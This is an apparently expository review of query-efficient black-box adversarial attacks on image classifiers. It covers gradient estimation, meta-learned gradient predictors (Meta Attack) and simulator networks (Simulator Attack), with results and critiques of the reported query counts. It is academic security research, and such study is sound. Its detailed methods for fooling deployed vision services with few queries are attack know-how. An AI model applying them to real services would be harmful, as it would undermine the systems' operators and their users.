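# Meta-learned attackers and simulator models for black-box attacks on image classifiers

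## Background: paying for queries, and learning to adapt

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier predicts the wrong class. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights, and can compute how each pixel affects the scores and change the pixels accordingly. In a black-box attack, the weights are hidden, so the attacker can only send images to the classifier and look at what it returns. The classifier under attack is called the target model, and a query is one image sent to it together with the output it returns.

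Queries take time and cost money. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) reported in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition, charged upwards of 2.40 dollars per thousand queries after the first 2,500, or about 2,400 dollars for an attack that needs a million. Much of the research on black-box attacks has aimed to reduce the number of queries. Meta-learned attacks do this by shifting work to an earlier stage. The attacker first trains a network on their own classifiers, called source models, and then uses it to attack an unseen target, meaning a model that was not among them.

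### The attack as an optimisation problem

A threat model specifies what the attacker can observe and how much they may change the input. In a score-based attack, the target model returns its scores for all classes, while in a decision-based attack it returns only the top label. Real services can fall in between. For example, the Google Cloud Vision service returned "confidence scores" for only some of the top classes, and these did not sum to one.

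Ilyas and colleagues attacked one classifier under all three conditions, each time trying to make it assign a photograph to a randomly chosen wrong class. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned all its scores, 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million when it returned only the label. Most of the learned attacks, and the formulas that follow, assume that scores are available.

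The perturbation bound ε is the largest change an attack may make to the image, measured in some norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it limits the change to each pixel value. A common choice is ε = 0.05 for values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which lets each value change by about 13 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker may concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

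Write $f_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on image $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, define an adversarial example as an image $\hat{x}$ whose highest-scoring class is not $y$, which lies within ε of $x$, and which is still a proper image with all its values between 0 and 1. To search for one, the attacker needs a quantity that measures progress before the prediction flips. The usual choice is a margin:

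$$\max_{\hat{x}\in[0,1]^d} L(\hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \varepsilon,\quad \text{number of queries} \le Q,$$

$$L(\hat{x}) = \max_{k\neq y} f_k(\hat{x}) - f_y(\hat{x}).$$

$L$ starts out negative, and the attack succeeds as soon as $L$ rises above zero. This is the untargeted attack, in which any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class $t$ in advance, and the margin becomes $f_t(\hat{x}) - \max_{k\neq t} f_k(\hat{x})$, which is harder to push above zero because only one class counts. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2020) uses these two losses; other papers flip the sign and minimise. $Q$ is the query budget, which *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) includes in the problem as a separate constraint. On ImageNet, a large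 collection of photographs used for testing in much of this work, 10,000 queries per image is standard.

Two measures recur in the results. The attack success rate is the share of images for which the attacker finds a valid adversarial example within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Papers on defences tend to report robust accuracy, especially for adversarial training, in which the defender trains the classifier on attacked images.

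Query counts can mislead because papers usually average them over successful attacks only, which makes an attack look more efficient if it fails on the hard images. In an ℓ2 comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues on the network Inception v3, the earlier attack SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and their own averaged 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and theirs on 7.1%. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and theirs averaged 352.

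### Estimating a gradient from scores

With the weights in hand, the standard white-box method is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step along it (in the ℓ∞ case, along the sign of each component), and clips the result back into the permitted region:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big).$$

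A black-box attacker cannot compute $\nabla L$, but can estimate it from values of $L$. Methods that do this are called zeroth-order optimisation because they use only the function's values, not its derivatives.

The most direct estimate nudges one pixel value at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on the symmetric finite difference

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

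where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $h$ is a small step (0.0001 in their experiments). They also took logarithms of the scores before forming the margin. A well-trained classifier often puts nearly all its probability on one class, and the logarithm evens this out while keeping the classes in order.

Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per pixel value. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries. A 64 × 64 image from TinyImageNet needs 24,576 queries, and a 299 × 299 image for Inception v3 needs 536,406. Each gradient is used for a single step, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. A limit of 10,000 queries allows one full gradient on CIFAR-10 and less than half of one on TinyImageNet. One-sided differences, which reuse the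 value at $x$, roughly halve the number of queries, but that is still too many for an attack that needs hundreds of steps.

To avoid making that many queries, Chen and colleagues picked coordinates at random and updated 128 at a time. For large images, they optimised a 32 × 32 pattern and scaled it up.

The alternative is to nudge all the pixels at once in a random direction. Natural evolution strategies (NES), an older optimisation method which Ilyas, Engstrom and their co-authors brought to this problem, draws random Gaussian vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and estimates

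$$\nabla L(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\, L(x + \sigma u_i).$$

The vectors come in opposite pairs, $u$ and $-u$. For each pair, the difference $L(x+\sigma u) - L(x-\sigma u)$ is approximately $2\sigma$ times the slope of the loss in direction $u$, so the sum adds up random directions, each weighted by how steeply the loss rises along it. On average, the result is approximately the gradient of the loss, and exactly the gradient of a smoothed loss, averaged over Gaussian noise around the image. The estimate now takes $n$ queries, whatever the size of the image.

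The attacker gives up accuracy. If the loss is close to linear near a CIFAR-10 image, a gradient estimate from 100 queries (50 pairs) has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Poor estimates turn out to be good enough, though. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, gave a single-step ℓ∞ attack the correct gradient sign on a random 20% of the coordinates and a coin flip on the rest. It still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images. (The coin flips come out right half the time, so about 60% of the signs were in fact correct.)

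The same paper proves a result that best explains why anyone would train an attacker. The NES estimate of the gradient is almost the same as the least-squares estimate, which is the best possible from a given number of queries when the gradient could be any vector at all. Under that assumption, no other method could do meaningfully better. But a classifier's gradient on a photograph is far from arbitrary, and whatever the attacker knows about it in advance (a prior) can reduce the number of queries it needs.

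### Two attacks designed by hand

Bandits, the attack that Ilyas and colleagues built on this observation, carries a running estimate of the gradient from step to step. Call it $v$. At each step the attacker draws a random direction $u$, queries the target model at two points, and corrects the estimate:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta_v\,\frac{L(x + h(v+\tau u)) - L(x + h(v - \tau u))}{\tau h}\,u.$$

If moving $v$ towards $u$ raises the loss more than moving it away, the attack shifts $v$ towards $u$. It then moves the image a step along $v$ and starts the next round from the corrected $v$ rather than from scratch. This is the ℓ2 version; under ℓ∞ the correction is multiplicative. Reusing $v$ works because successive gradients along the path of an attack have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Storing $v$ at low resolution reduces the number of queries further, since neighbouring pixels tend to have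 similar gradients. Against Inception v3 under an ℓ∞ bound, with a limit of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images and averaged 1,735 queries on the others, while Bandits failed on 4.6% and averaged 1,117.

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a random search that estimates no gradient. Under the ℓ∞ bound, it starts by covering the image in vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel shifted by +ε or −ε. It then repeatedly proposes a square at a random position, with a random choice of +ε or −ε in each channel, uses one query to measure the loss, and keeps the square only if the loss rises. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) gives the default size of the first square for CIFAR-10 as 30% of the image. With that setting, the side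 shrinks from 18 pixels to 12 after ten queries and to a single pixel after 8,000. On Inception v3 under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, Square Attack had a 0.3% failure rate and averaged 197 queries, while Bandits had a 3.4% failure rate and averaged 957.

Square Attack's efficiency depends more on the details of its proposals than on random search itself. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random signs, the average number of queries on a ResNet-50 network rose from 73 to 401. They attribute the advantage of squares to the small square filters that convolutional networks use to process images. So Square Attack also has a prior, built into the shape of its guesses, and people needed some trial and error to find it.

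### Learning to adapt

Meta-learning trains a network on many related problems, called tasks, so that it can learn a new one from very little data, whereas ordinary training fits the network's weights to one problem. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) describe this in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* as treating whole tasks as training examples.

*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) illustrates the benefit of meta-learning with a toy problem. Each task is a sine wave with its own height and phase, and the network has to reproduce the whole curve from a few points on it. Joint training, which trains one network on all the waves at once, is useless here because the waves average to zero everywhere, so the best single answer is a flat line. A meta-trained network also outputs roughly a flat line at first, but it has learned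 starting weights from which a short run of ordinary training brings it close to the right wave. In the paper's demonstration, this takes 32 gradient steps on ten points.

In an attack, a task is typically one source model or one image, and the "few points" are the target's answers to a handful of queries. Adaptation means fine-tuning the meta-trained network on those answers during the attack.

The training has two nested loops. Let $\theta$ be the starting weights and $J_i$ the loss on task $i$. The inner loop does what the network will later have to do for real, and takes one or more gradient steps on a small sample from the task:

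$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla J_i(\theta).$$

The outer loop then changes $\theta$ so that the next inner loop ends up somewhere better. Methods differ in how they make that change.

MAML, the algorithm of Finn and colleagues, asks for the starting weights whose adapted versions do best:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i J_i(\theta_i'), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i J_i(\theta_i').$$

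It measures the loss at $\theta_i'$, on fresh data from the task, but takes the derivative with respect to $\theta$. The chain rule has to pass through the inner step, which for one step gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta_i') = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 J_i(\theta)\big)\,\nabla J_i(\theta_i').$$

The matrix of second derivatives in the bracket describes how shifting the starting point changes the inner step. Computing its effect takes an additional backward pass, and with many inner steps the whole chain has to be unrolled. First-order MAML avoids this computation by replacing the bracket with the identity. Finn and colleagues found that it did nearly as well as full MAML on a standard image benchmark.

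Reptile, from Nichol and colleagues, drops the second derivatives and the fresh data as well. It samples a task, trains on it for $k$ ordinary steps to reach weights $\tilde\theta$, and moves the starting point part of the way there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,(\tilde\theta - \theta).$$

It is not obvious that this should work, because Reptile with a single inner step is exactly joint training, which fails on the sine waves. The two methods differ only when Reptile takes two or more steps. Nichol and colleagues expand the updates of all these methods for small step sizes and find the same two terms in each. One lowers the average loss over tasks, as joint training does. The other makes gradients from different batches of the same task agree more, so that a step on one batch also helps on the next, which speeds up adaptation. Relative to the first term, MAML gives the second four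 times as much weight as Reptile does with the same number of inner steps. In both methods this weight grows with the size and number of the steps, so with few or small inner steps, meta-training can differ only slightly from joint training.

According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), Reptile saves time and memory compared with MAML because it does not differentiate through the training path, but it has a weaker theoretical basis and may give slightly worse results in some settings. Du and colleagues train their attacker with Reptile, while Ma and colleagues train theirs with a MAML-style update that keeps the second derivatives.

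### Computation in exchange for queries

If only prior knowledge can beat NES, the attacker must either build it in by hand, as Bandits and Square Attack do, or learn it from source models, as a meta-trained attacker does. The attacker can compute the source models' gradients directly and query these models without limit. Meta-training therefore uses more computation on the attacker's own machines to reduce the number of queries to the target.

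Some attacks rely on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can fully inspect and uses in place of the target. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that the reported savings in queries for these attacks leave out the computation needed to train the surrogate, which is heavy at the scale of ImageNet. The same objection applies to meta-training, but it weakens as the number of attacked images grows, since the attacker trains once and attacks many times. Meta-training also has an advantage over the older kind of surrogate, which the attacker trains by querying the target and has to train again for each new target.

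The learned attackers differ most in what the network outputs. In Du and colleagues' Meta Attack, the network outputs a gradient as large as the image (3,072 numbers on CIFAR-10), which replaces most of the finite differences. In Ma and colleagues' Simulator Attack, it outputs the target's scores (ten numbers on CIFAR-10), so the attacker can run Bandits and send a large part of its queries to the network instead of the target. Yatsura and colleagues' network chooses the size and colour of the next square in Square Attack. Every proposal still uses a query, but fewer queries are wasted. A network can also output the perturbation itself. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention an early attack in which a trained model predicted adversarial images and gradient estimation then refined them. If the prediction is right the first time, the attacker needs only one query, to check that it worked.

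## Meta Attack: a network that predicts the target's gradient

Du and colleagues presented Meta Attack at ICLR 2020. The attacker trains a small network, the meta attacker, to predict a gradient from an image. During the attack, the attacker occasionally takes measurements from the unseen target and uses them to bring the network's predictions closer to the target's actual gradient.

### Training on other models' gradients

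The training data are pairs of an image and a gradient. The attacker passes each training image $x$, with correct class $y$, through source models $M_1, \dots, M_n$ and computes for each

$$\ell_i(x) = \max\Big(\log M_i(x)_y - \max_{k\neq y}\log M_i(x)_k,\; 0\Big),$$

where $M_i(x)_k$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to class $k$. This is the usual margin with its sign reversed, so the attacker now wants to make it smaller, and it reaches zero when the prediction flips. One backward pass then gives the gradient $g_i = \nabla_x \ell_i(x)$. The loss needs only the probabilities of the correct class and its strongest rival, so in an untargeted attack the target can hide the rest of its scores. Du and colleagues assume access to the top few probabilities only.

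Meta Attack used 10,000 training images from each dataset. The three source models for CIFAR-10 were the convolutional networks VGG13, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. That makes 30,000 backward passes for CIFAR-10, much less computation than training the classifiers.

The meta attacker is structured like an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then expands it. Four convolutional layers halve the resolution three times, and four deconvolutional layers restore it, so the output is the same size as the image. No layer depends on a fixed image size, so the same design works for 32 × 32 images from CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 images from TinyImageNet. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, needs a separate, slimmer version because its images have one colour channel instead of three. Based on the listed layer sizes, the network has at most a few million weights.

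Each source model is one task. In each round of meta-training, the attacker draws a small batch of images $X_s$ with their gradients $G_i^s$ from task $i$, and takes an inner step on the squared error between the predicted and the true gradients:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \big\|A_\theta(X_s) - G_i^s\big\|_2^2.$$

$A_\theta$ is the meta attacker with weights $\theta$. After one pass over all the tasks comes the Reptile update, which moves the starting weights towards the average of the adapted ones:

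$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i' - \theta).$$

Du and colleagues' printed algorithm takes only one inner-loop step, which reduces Reptile to ordinary joint training on all the source models. They allow "one or multiple" inner steps in the text, but the procedure is only really meta-learning when there are several.

Joint training is more promising here than on the sine waves that Nichol and colleagues used to show its limits. Under a squared error, the best single prediction for an image is the average of the source models' gradients. Classifiers trained on the same photographs partly agree about which pixels matter, so their average gradient still points in a useful direction. Where they disagree, the average shrinks towards zero, so before any adaptation the network's largest outputs should be at the pixel values where the source models agree most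 strongly.

The network is trained on clean images, but during the attack it has to predict gradients for images that have already been partly perturbed. It has to predict the gradient's size accurately as well as its direction, because the attack multiplies the prediction by a fixed step size. Fine-tuning on the target's outputs has to compensate for the change in images, errors in gradient size, and differences between the target and the source models.

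### The attack loop

The attack starts from the clean image and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current image through the meta attacker to get a predicted gradient $g_t$. This takes no queries.
2. Take the $q$ positions with the largest entries in $g_t$ and change only those pixel values, by $x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, g_t$ at those positions.
3. Send the changed image to the target, which takes one query, and stop if the predicted class is now wrong.
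4. In every $m$-th iteration, measure instead of predicting. Take the $q$ positions chosen from the previous iteration's gradient, and estimate the target's gradient there by symmetric finite differences, at two queries per position. Fine-tune the network for a few gradient steps on its squared error at those positions. Then move the image along the measured values.

(Du and colleagues print the update with a plus sign. With the loss above, that would strengthen the correct class, so the minus sign must be hidden in their convention for the loss or the step size.)

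A full cycle of $m$ iterations therefore takes $2q + m$ queries. On CIFAR-10, with $q = 500$ and $m = 5$, that comes to 1,000 queries for the measurements and five for the checks. Measuring every pixel value would take 6,144 queries per iteration. Measuring only 500 positions cuts this by a factor of six, and measuring in only one iteration out of five cuts it by another factor of five, to about 200.

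The first measurement comes in the fifth iteration. An image that flips earlier, on the strength of what the network learned offline, costs at most four queries. One that flips between the fifth and the ninth iteration costs a little over 1,000, and one that lasts until the tenth costs a little over 2,000. The reported average on CIFAR-10 is 1,583 queries, or about one and a half rounds of measurement. The settings for the other datasets give similarly short attacks:

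| Dataset and target | Pixel values | $q$ | $m$ | Queries per round | Average queries, untargeted | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 784 | 128 | 5 | 256 | 749 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 3,072 | 500 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,583 | 1.6 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet34 | 12,288 | 500 | 3 | 1,000 | 3,268 | 3.3 |

On TinyImageNet, Meta Attack measures the gradient at only 4% of the pixel values in each round. The network predicts the rest and also selects which values to measure, whereas ZOO picks its 128 coordinates at random.

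Du and colleagues tried a range of values for $q$ and the step size on CIFAR-10, and chose $q = 500$ positions and a step size of 0.004. Raising $q$ from 350 towards 600 increased the success rate, but also the number of queries and the size of the perturbation. A larger step size increased the success rate and reduced the number of queries, but also made the perturbation larger.

### Results on unseen targets

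Du and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly selected images from each dataset. The meta attacker had not trained on any of the target models, but some were close relatives of the source models. On TinyImageNet, the source models were VGG13, VGG16 and ResNet18, and the targets were VGG19 and ResNet34, deeper versions of the same designs. CIFAR-10 is the harder test because its target, ResNet18, had no close relative among the source models, which were two VGG networks and GoogLeNet.

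The attack does not enforce a fixed perturbation bound in these experiments. Du and colleagues instead report the average ℓ2 length of the change, so an attack can look better on success rate or queries by changing the image more. The table leaves out three of their baselines. Two of them, Decision Boundary and Opt-attack, use only the top label and so have much less information. Du and colleagues ran the third, FW-black, only on CIFAR-10, where it averaged 5,021 queries untargeted and 6,987 targeted, more than Meta Attack in both cases. AutoZOOM is a version of ZOO that uses an autoencoder to reduce queries.

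| Target and goal | Attack | Success | Average ℓ2 change | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, untargeted | ZOO | 100% | 0.30 | 8,192 |
| | AutoZOOM | 100% | 0.28 | 3,112 |
| | Bandits | 91% | 0.33 | 4,491 |
| | Meta Attack | 94% | 0.34 | 1,583 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet34, untargeted | ZOO | 100% | 0.47 | 25,344 |
| | AutoZOOM | 100% | 0.45 | 9,770 |
| | Bandits | 73% | 0.49 | 9,978 |
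| | Meta Attack | 99% | 0.53 | 3,268 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, targeted | ZOO | 100% | 0.55 | 66,400 |
| | AutoZOOM | 100% | 0.51 | 9,082 |
| | Meta Attack | 93% | 0.77 | 3,667 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet34, targeted | ZOO | 60% | 1.03 | 88,966 |
| | AutoZOOM | 95% | 1.15 | 52,174 |
| | Meta Attack | 54% | 1.21 | 12,897 |

On CIFAR-10, Meta Attack needed half as many queries on average as AutoZOOM, the best baseline, but it failed on 6% of the images and changed the others somewhat more than AutoZOOM did. This average may leave out the failed attacks. If so, Meta Attack still used fewer queries per success than AutoZOOM unless each failed image took about 24,000 queries or more.

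On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, Du and colleagues also plotted success rate against the query limit. Meta Attack succeeded more often than ZOO and AutoZOOM at every limit they tried. On CIFAR-10 the order must reverse at some higher limit, since ZOO and AutoZOOM eventually succeed on every image. Meta Attack's advantage is greatest when the attacker can make few queries.

Meta Attack's strongest results are the untargeted ones on TinyImageNet, where it reached 99% success on both target models with about a third of AutoZOOM's queries. Its changes to the images were about the same size as AutoZOOM's on VGG19 (0.53 against 0.54) and about a sixth larger on ResNet34.

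The Bandits rows are harder to interpret. Bandits failed on under 5% of images when Ilyas and colleagues tested it on Inception v3, which takes far larger images. Here it failed on 27% of TinyImageNet images and averaged nearly 10,000 queries on ResNet34. The two experiments used different norms and allowed different amounts of change to the images, so the results need not agree, but the gap is large enough to make Bandits a doubtful baseline in this table.

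For the targeted attacks, Du and colleagues chose the class that follows the correct one in the dataset's numbering. On CIFAR-10, the result resembled the untargeted one, with 93% success for 40% of AutoZOOM's queries, but the average change was 50% larger. On TinyImageNet, success fell to 54% against both target models, while AutoZOOM reached 87% on VGG19 and 95% on ResNet34. Du and colleagues call their noise and success rates comparable to the baselines', which does not fit these results. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparative evaluation of black-box attacks, identifies the targeted setting as the one where Meta Attack saves the most queries. The averages support this, but the attack failed on nearly half the TinyImageNet images, so its low averages there may partly reflect which images it succeeded on.

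This is probably because the meta attacker takes only the image as input and is trained on gradients of the untargeted margin, so before fine-tuning it has no information about which class the attacker wants. Its prediction can help lower the correct class's score, which both kinds of attack require, but the meta attacker has to learn the direction towards the chosen class entirely from fine-tuning. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and each round of fine-tuning covers 500 of 12,288 positions, whereas CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and each round covers a sixth of the image.

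### How accurate the predicted gradients are

Du and colleagues compared the meta attacker's gradients with the true ones, which they could compute because they owned the target. On TinyImageNet with ResNet34 and an untargeted loss, the meta attacker's gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.356 with the true gradient, against 0.395 for ZOO's estimates. With a targeted loss, the gap was much wider, at 0.225 against 0.363, and the meta attacker's success rate also dropped.

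Beside these similarities they list query counts. The untargeted attack takes 3,268 queries with Meta Attack and 25,344 with ZOO, nearly eight times as many, and the targeted one takes 12,897 and 88,966. These are the averages for whole attacks from the results above, so they do not show how many queries a single gradient takes. Finite differences can also do better than ZOO's similarity of 0.395, since measuring every position with a small step would give a similarity close to 1. ZOO's figure is presumably so low because it measures only some of the positions at a time.

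For comparison, on an image with $d$ pixel values, an NES estimate from $k$ pairs of random directions has a cosine similarity of roughly $\sqrt{k/d}$ with the true gradient. To reach 0.356 on a TinyImageNet image, NES would need about 1,600 pairs, or more than 3,000 queries, for every step of the attack. Meta Attack uses about 1,000 queries per round and takes three steps in each round, which is about 330 queries per step. With that many queries, NES would reach a similarity of only about 0.12.

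Meta Attack spreads its 3,268 queries over the steps of the attack, whereas NES needs about that many to estimate a single gradient with almost exactly the same similarity. Meta Attack needs fewer queries per gradient because a measurement at 500 positions improves the network's output for the whole image, and the network keeps that improvement for the next steps. Du and colleagues do not report the similarity for each iteration, so their test does not show how much of the 0.356 similarity comes from the meta-training and how much from the measurements.

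The network's usefulness against a new target also depends on how similar the target's gradients are to those of the source classifiers. *RobustBlack* (2024) measured gradient similarity on 1,000 ImageNet images for many pairs of surrogate and target. Targets trained to resist attack had gradients more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the robust surrogates differed greatly from the target in architecture and size. A meta attacker trained only on ordinary classifiers would therefore start from a worse guess against a robust target.

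### Later attacks that learn from substitute models' gradients

The closest successor to Meta Attack is META-NES-ADAM, from *Towards High Transferability on Neural Network for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Zhai, Zou and colleagues, 2023). It keeps the pairs of images and gradients, the squared error, the Reptile update and nearly the same autoencoder, but changes how the attack estimates the gradient and updates the image.

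For the periodic measurement, they replace finite differences at 500 positions with an NES estimate over the whole image. They argue that sorting the positions takes computation and that measuring only the top $q$ loses accuracy. NES also loses accuracy, since their CIFAR-10 estimates use 400 queries, two for each of 200 random directions, and reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.26 with the true gradient. Meta Attack fine-tunes on nearly exact values for a sixth of the image, while META-NES-ADAM fine-tunes on noisy values for all of it. The NES version uses less than half as many queries per round.

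They update the image with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients and scales each pixel value's step by the recent size of its gradient. Averaging over several steps should cancel some of the noise. With plain NES and no network, adding Adam raised the targeted success rate against a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 81.8% to 91.9%, but lowered it against a WideResNet-28-10 from 95.1% to 93.3%.

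In the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, META-NES-ADAM averaged 960 queries, with success rates of 100% on ResNet18 and 99.8% on WideResNet-28-10. Zhai and colleagues compare this with 8,000 queries for NES with Adam alone, and attribute the difference to meta-learning. But 20 iterations with 200 pairs of queries use exactly 8,000, and the 61,440 queries for full finite differences are exactly ten iterations of 6,144. It looks as if the baselines ran their whole schedule on every image, while META-NES-ADAM stops as soon as the label changes. Its own full schedule, 80 iterations with a measurement in every fourth, would also use 8,000 queries. Some of the reduction, possibly a good deal of it, comes from stopping early, which NES could also do.

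The targeted results are a little better. META-NES-ADAM reached 97.4% on ResNet18 with 2,244 queries, where NES with Adam reached 91.9% with 8,000. On WideResNet-28-10, it reached 92.8% with 2,914 queries, just below the 93.3% of the attack without the network. The predicted steps use no queries, so the attack can take four times as many steps for the same number of queries, which may explain the higher success rate on ResNet18. Zhai and colleagues also report that the learned version catches up with NES and Adam only as the attack strength increases, so it is at a disadvantage when the permitted steps are small.

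They did not run Meta Attack alongside their own method, and the published numbers are not comparable. In the untargeted attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, their average ℓ2 change was 1.2, while Du and colleagues' was 0.34. An attacker allowed to change the image three and a half times as much should need fewer queries regardless of the method.

An attacker who owns source models can also do without a predictor. Meta Attack trains a second network to approximate the source models' gradients, but the attacker could compute a source model's gradient at the current image exactly, without querying the target. On a TinyImageNet image, even a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the target's gradient is worth about as much as 1,100 random directions. The predictor does combine several source models, and the attacker can fine-tune it on the target's outputs. But the attacker can fine-tune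 a surrogate too. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes LeBA, an attack that keeps updating its surrogate by querying the target.

Several other attacks take their directions straight from a surrogate:

- EigenBA, the method of *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black Box Models* (2022), starts from the surrogate's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to the pixels. Its right singular vectors are the directions in which a small change moves the outputs most, and the attack spends its queries along them. It requires one pretrained model and no training data, whereas Meta Attack needed 10,000 images.
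- Prior-OPT, from *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), works with the top label only. Every value in its gradient estimate then takes a binary search with several queries, so information that costs no queries is worth even more than in a score-based attack. It combines surrogate gradients with random directions, and the accompanying theorem expresses the expected accuracy of the estimate through the cosine similarity between each surrogate gradient and the true one.
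- *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses a surrogate to decide the order in which to try pixels. That is the job of the top-$q$ choice in Meta Attack, without a trained attacker.

Newer attacks that need an estimated gradient do not necessarily learn to estimate it either. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) generates adversarial images with a diffusion model, which it steers with a gradient of the target's scores. It estimates that gradient from queries by adapting six existing hand-designed attacks, including NES, Bandits and Square Attack.

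Later attacks that still train a model in advance mostly have it learn something other than the gradient. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) reviews attacks that use learned priors, and its examples model perturbations or features. CGAttack, for instance, learns a distribution of adversarial perturbations for a given image, transfers part of the learned parameters, and updates the rest with queries to the target. Meta Attack combines advance training and target queries in a similar way, but it learns to predict gradients instead of perturbations.

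*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) meta-trains a generator on a surrogate's gradients but deliberately does not teach it to reproduce the mapping from image to gradient, because perturbations that follow the surrogate's exact gradient seem to "overfit" that surrogate. When the surrogate and target were both ResNet-50s, such perturbations fooled the target every time, and the generator did much worse. The generator instead learns what successful perturbations have in common across many images, which is intended to transfer better to an unseen model. Meta Attack lies between the two approaches. Its network closely imitates the gradients of several models rather than one, and it depends on the target's outputs to correct the imitation.

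## Simulator Attack: a network that imitates the target after a few queries

Ma and colleagues released the Simulator Attack in 2020 and presented it at the CVPR conference in 2021. It runs Bandits but sends most of the probe images to a network, called the Simulator, that imitates the target's scores. The Simulator outputs one score per class (100 for CIFAR-100, a set of pictures similar to CIFAR-10's), so its output doesn't grow with the size of the image as it does in Meta Attack.

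The target returns a score for every class, but the Bandits attack reduces these to a single loss value, uses it for one step and discards it. The Simulator Attack keeps the scores and fine-tunes the Simulator on them.

Earlier model-stealing attacks also trained an imitation of the target. The attacker sends the target a large set of synthetic images, trains a substitute on the outputs, and then attacks the substitute with white-box methods. This takes many queries, which the target's operator can defend against. *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Zhang et al., 2022) points out that such substitutes also need the target's training data, which is hard to obtain, and that methods which generate their own images instead are unstable and inefficient. The Simulator learns from other classifiers beforehand and needs only 20 queries to a new target before it starts to stand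 in for the target. But it outputs one score per class, so the attacker still needs source models that sort images into the same classes as the target, and a separate Simulator for each dataset.

### Training on recorded attacks

In each iteration, Bandits compares two probes, which are slightly nudged copies of the current image. In the ℓ2 experiments, each nudge has a length of 0.01, so the probes are at most 0.02 apart. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each value typically differs between the probes by less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In the ℓ∞ experiments, the nudges are ten times longer, and a typical value differs by about one step.

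A network can match a classifier's predictions on ordinary photographs and still get the wrong sign for the small difference in loss between two nearby probes, which moves Bandits' gradient estimate the wrong way. Ma and colleagues therefore train the Simulator on probes from real attacks. They attribute Meta Attack's inaccurate predictions during an attack to the lack of such training data.

To create each task, the attacker picks a training image and a source model at random, runs Bandits against that model, and records 100 consecutive pairs of probes with the model's logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. According to *MetaSimulator* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, the 100 iterations start at a random point in the attack, so the Simulator sees images at many stages of perturbation. The 30,000 tasks contain six million probes.

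Ma and colleagues use 14 source models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, listed in their supplement, and seven of these are plain ResNets of different depths. For TinyImageNet they use 16, from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. None of the targets is among the source models, but calling the targets' architectures "completely different", as they do, is an overstatement. One TinyImageNet target is DenseNet-121, and the source models include DenseNet-161, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201.

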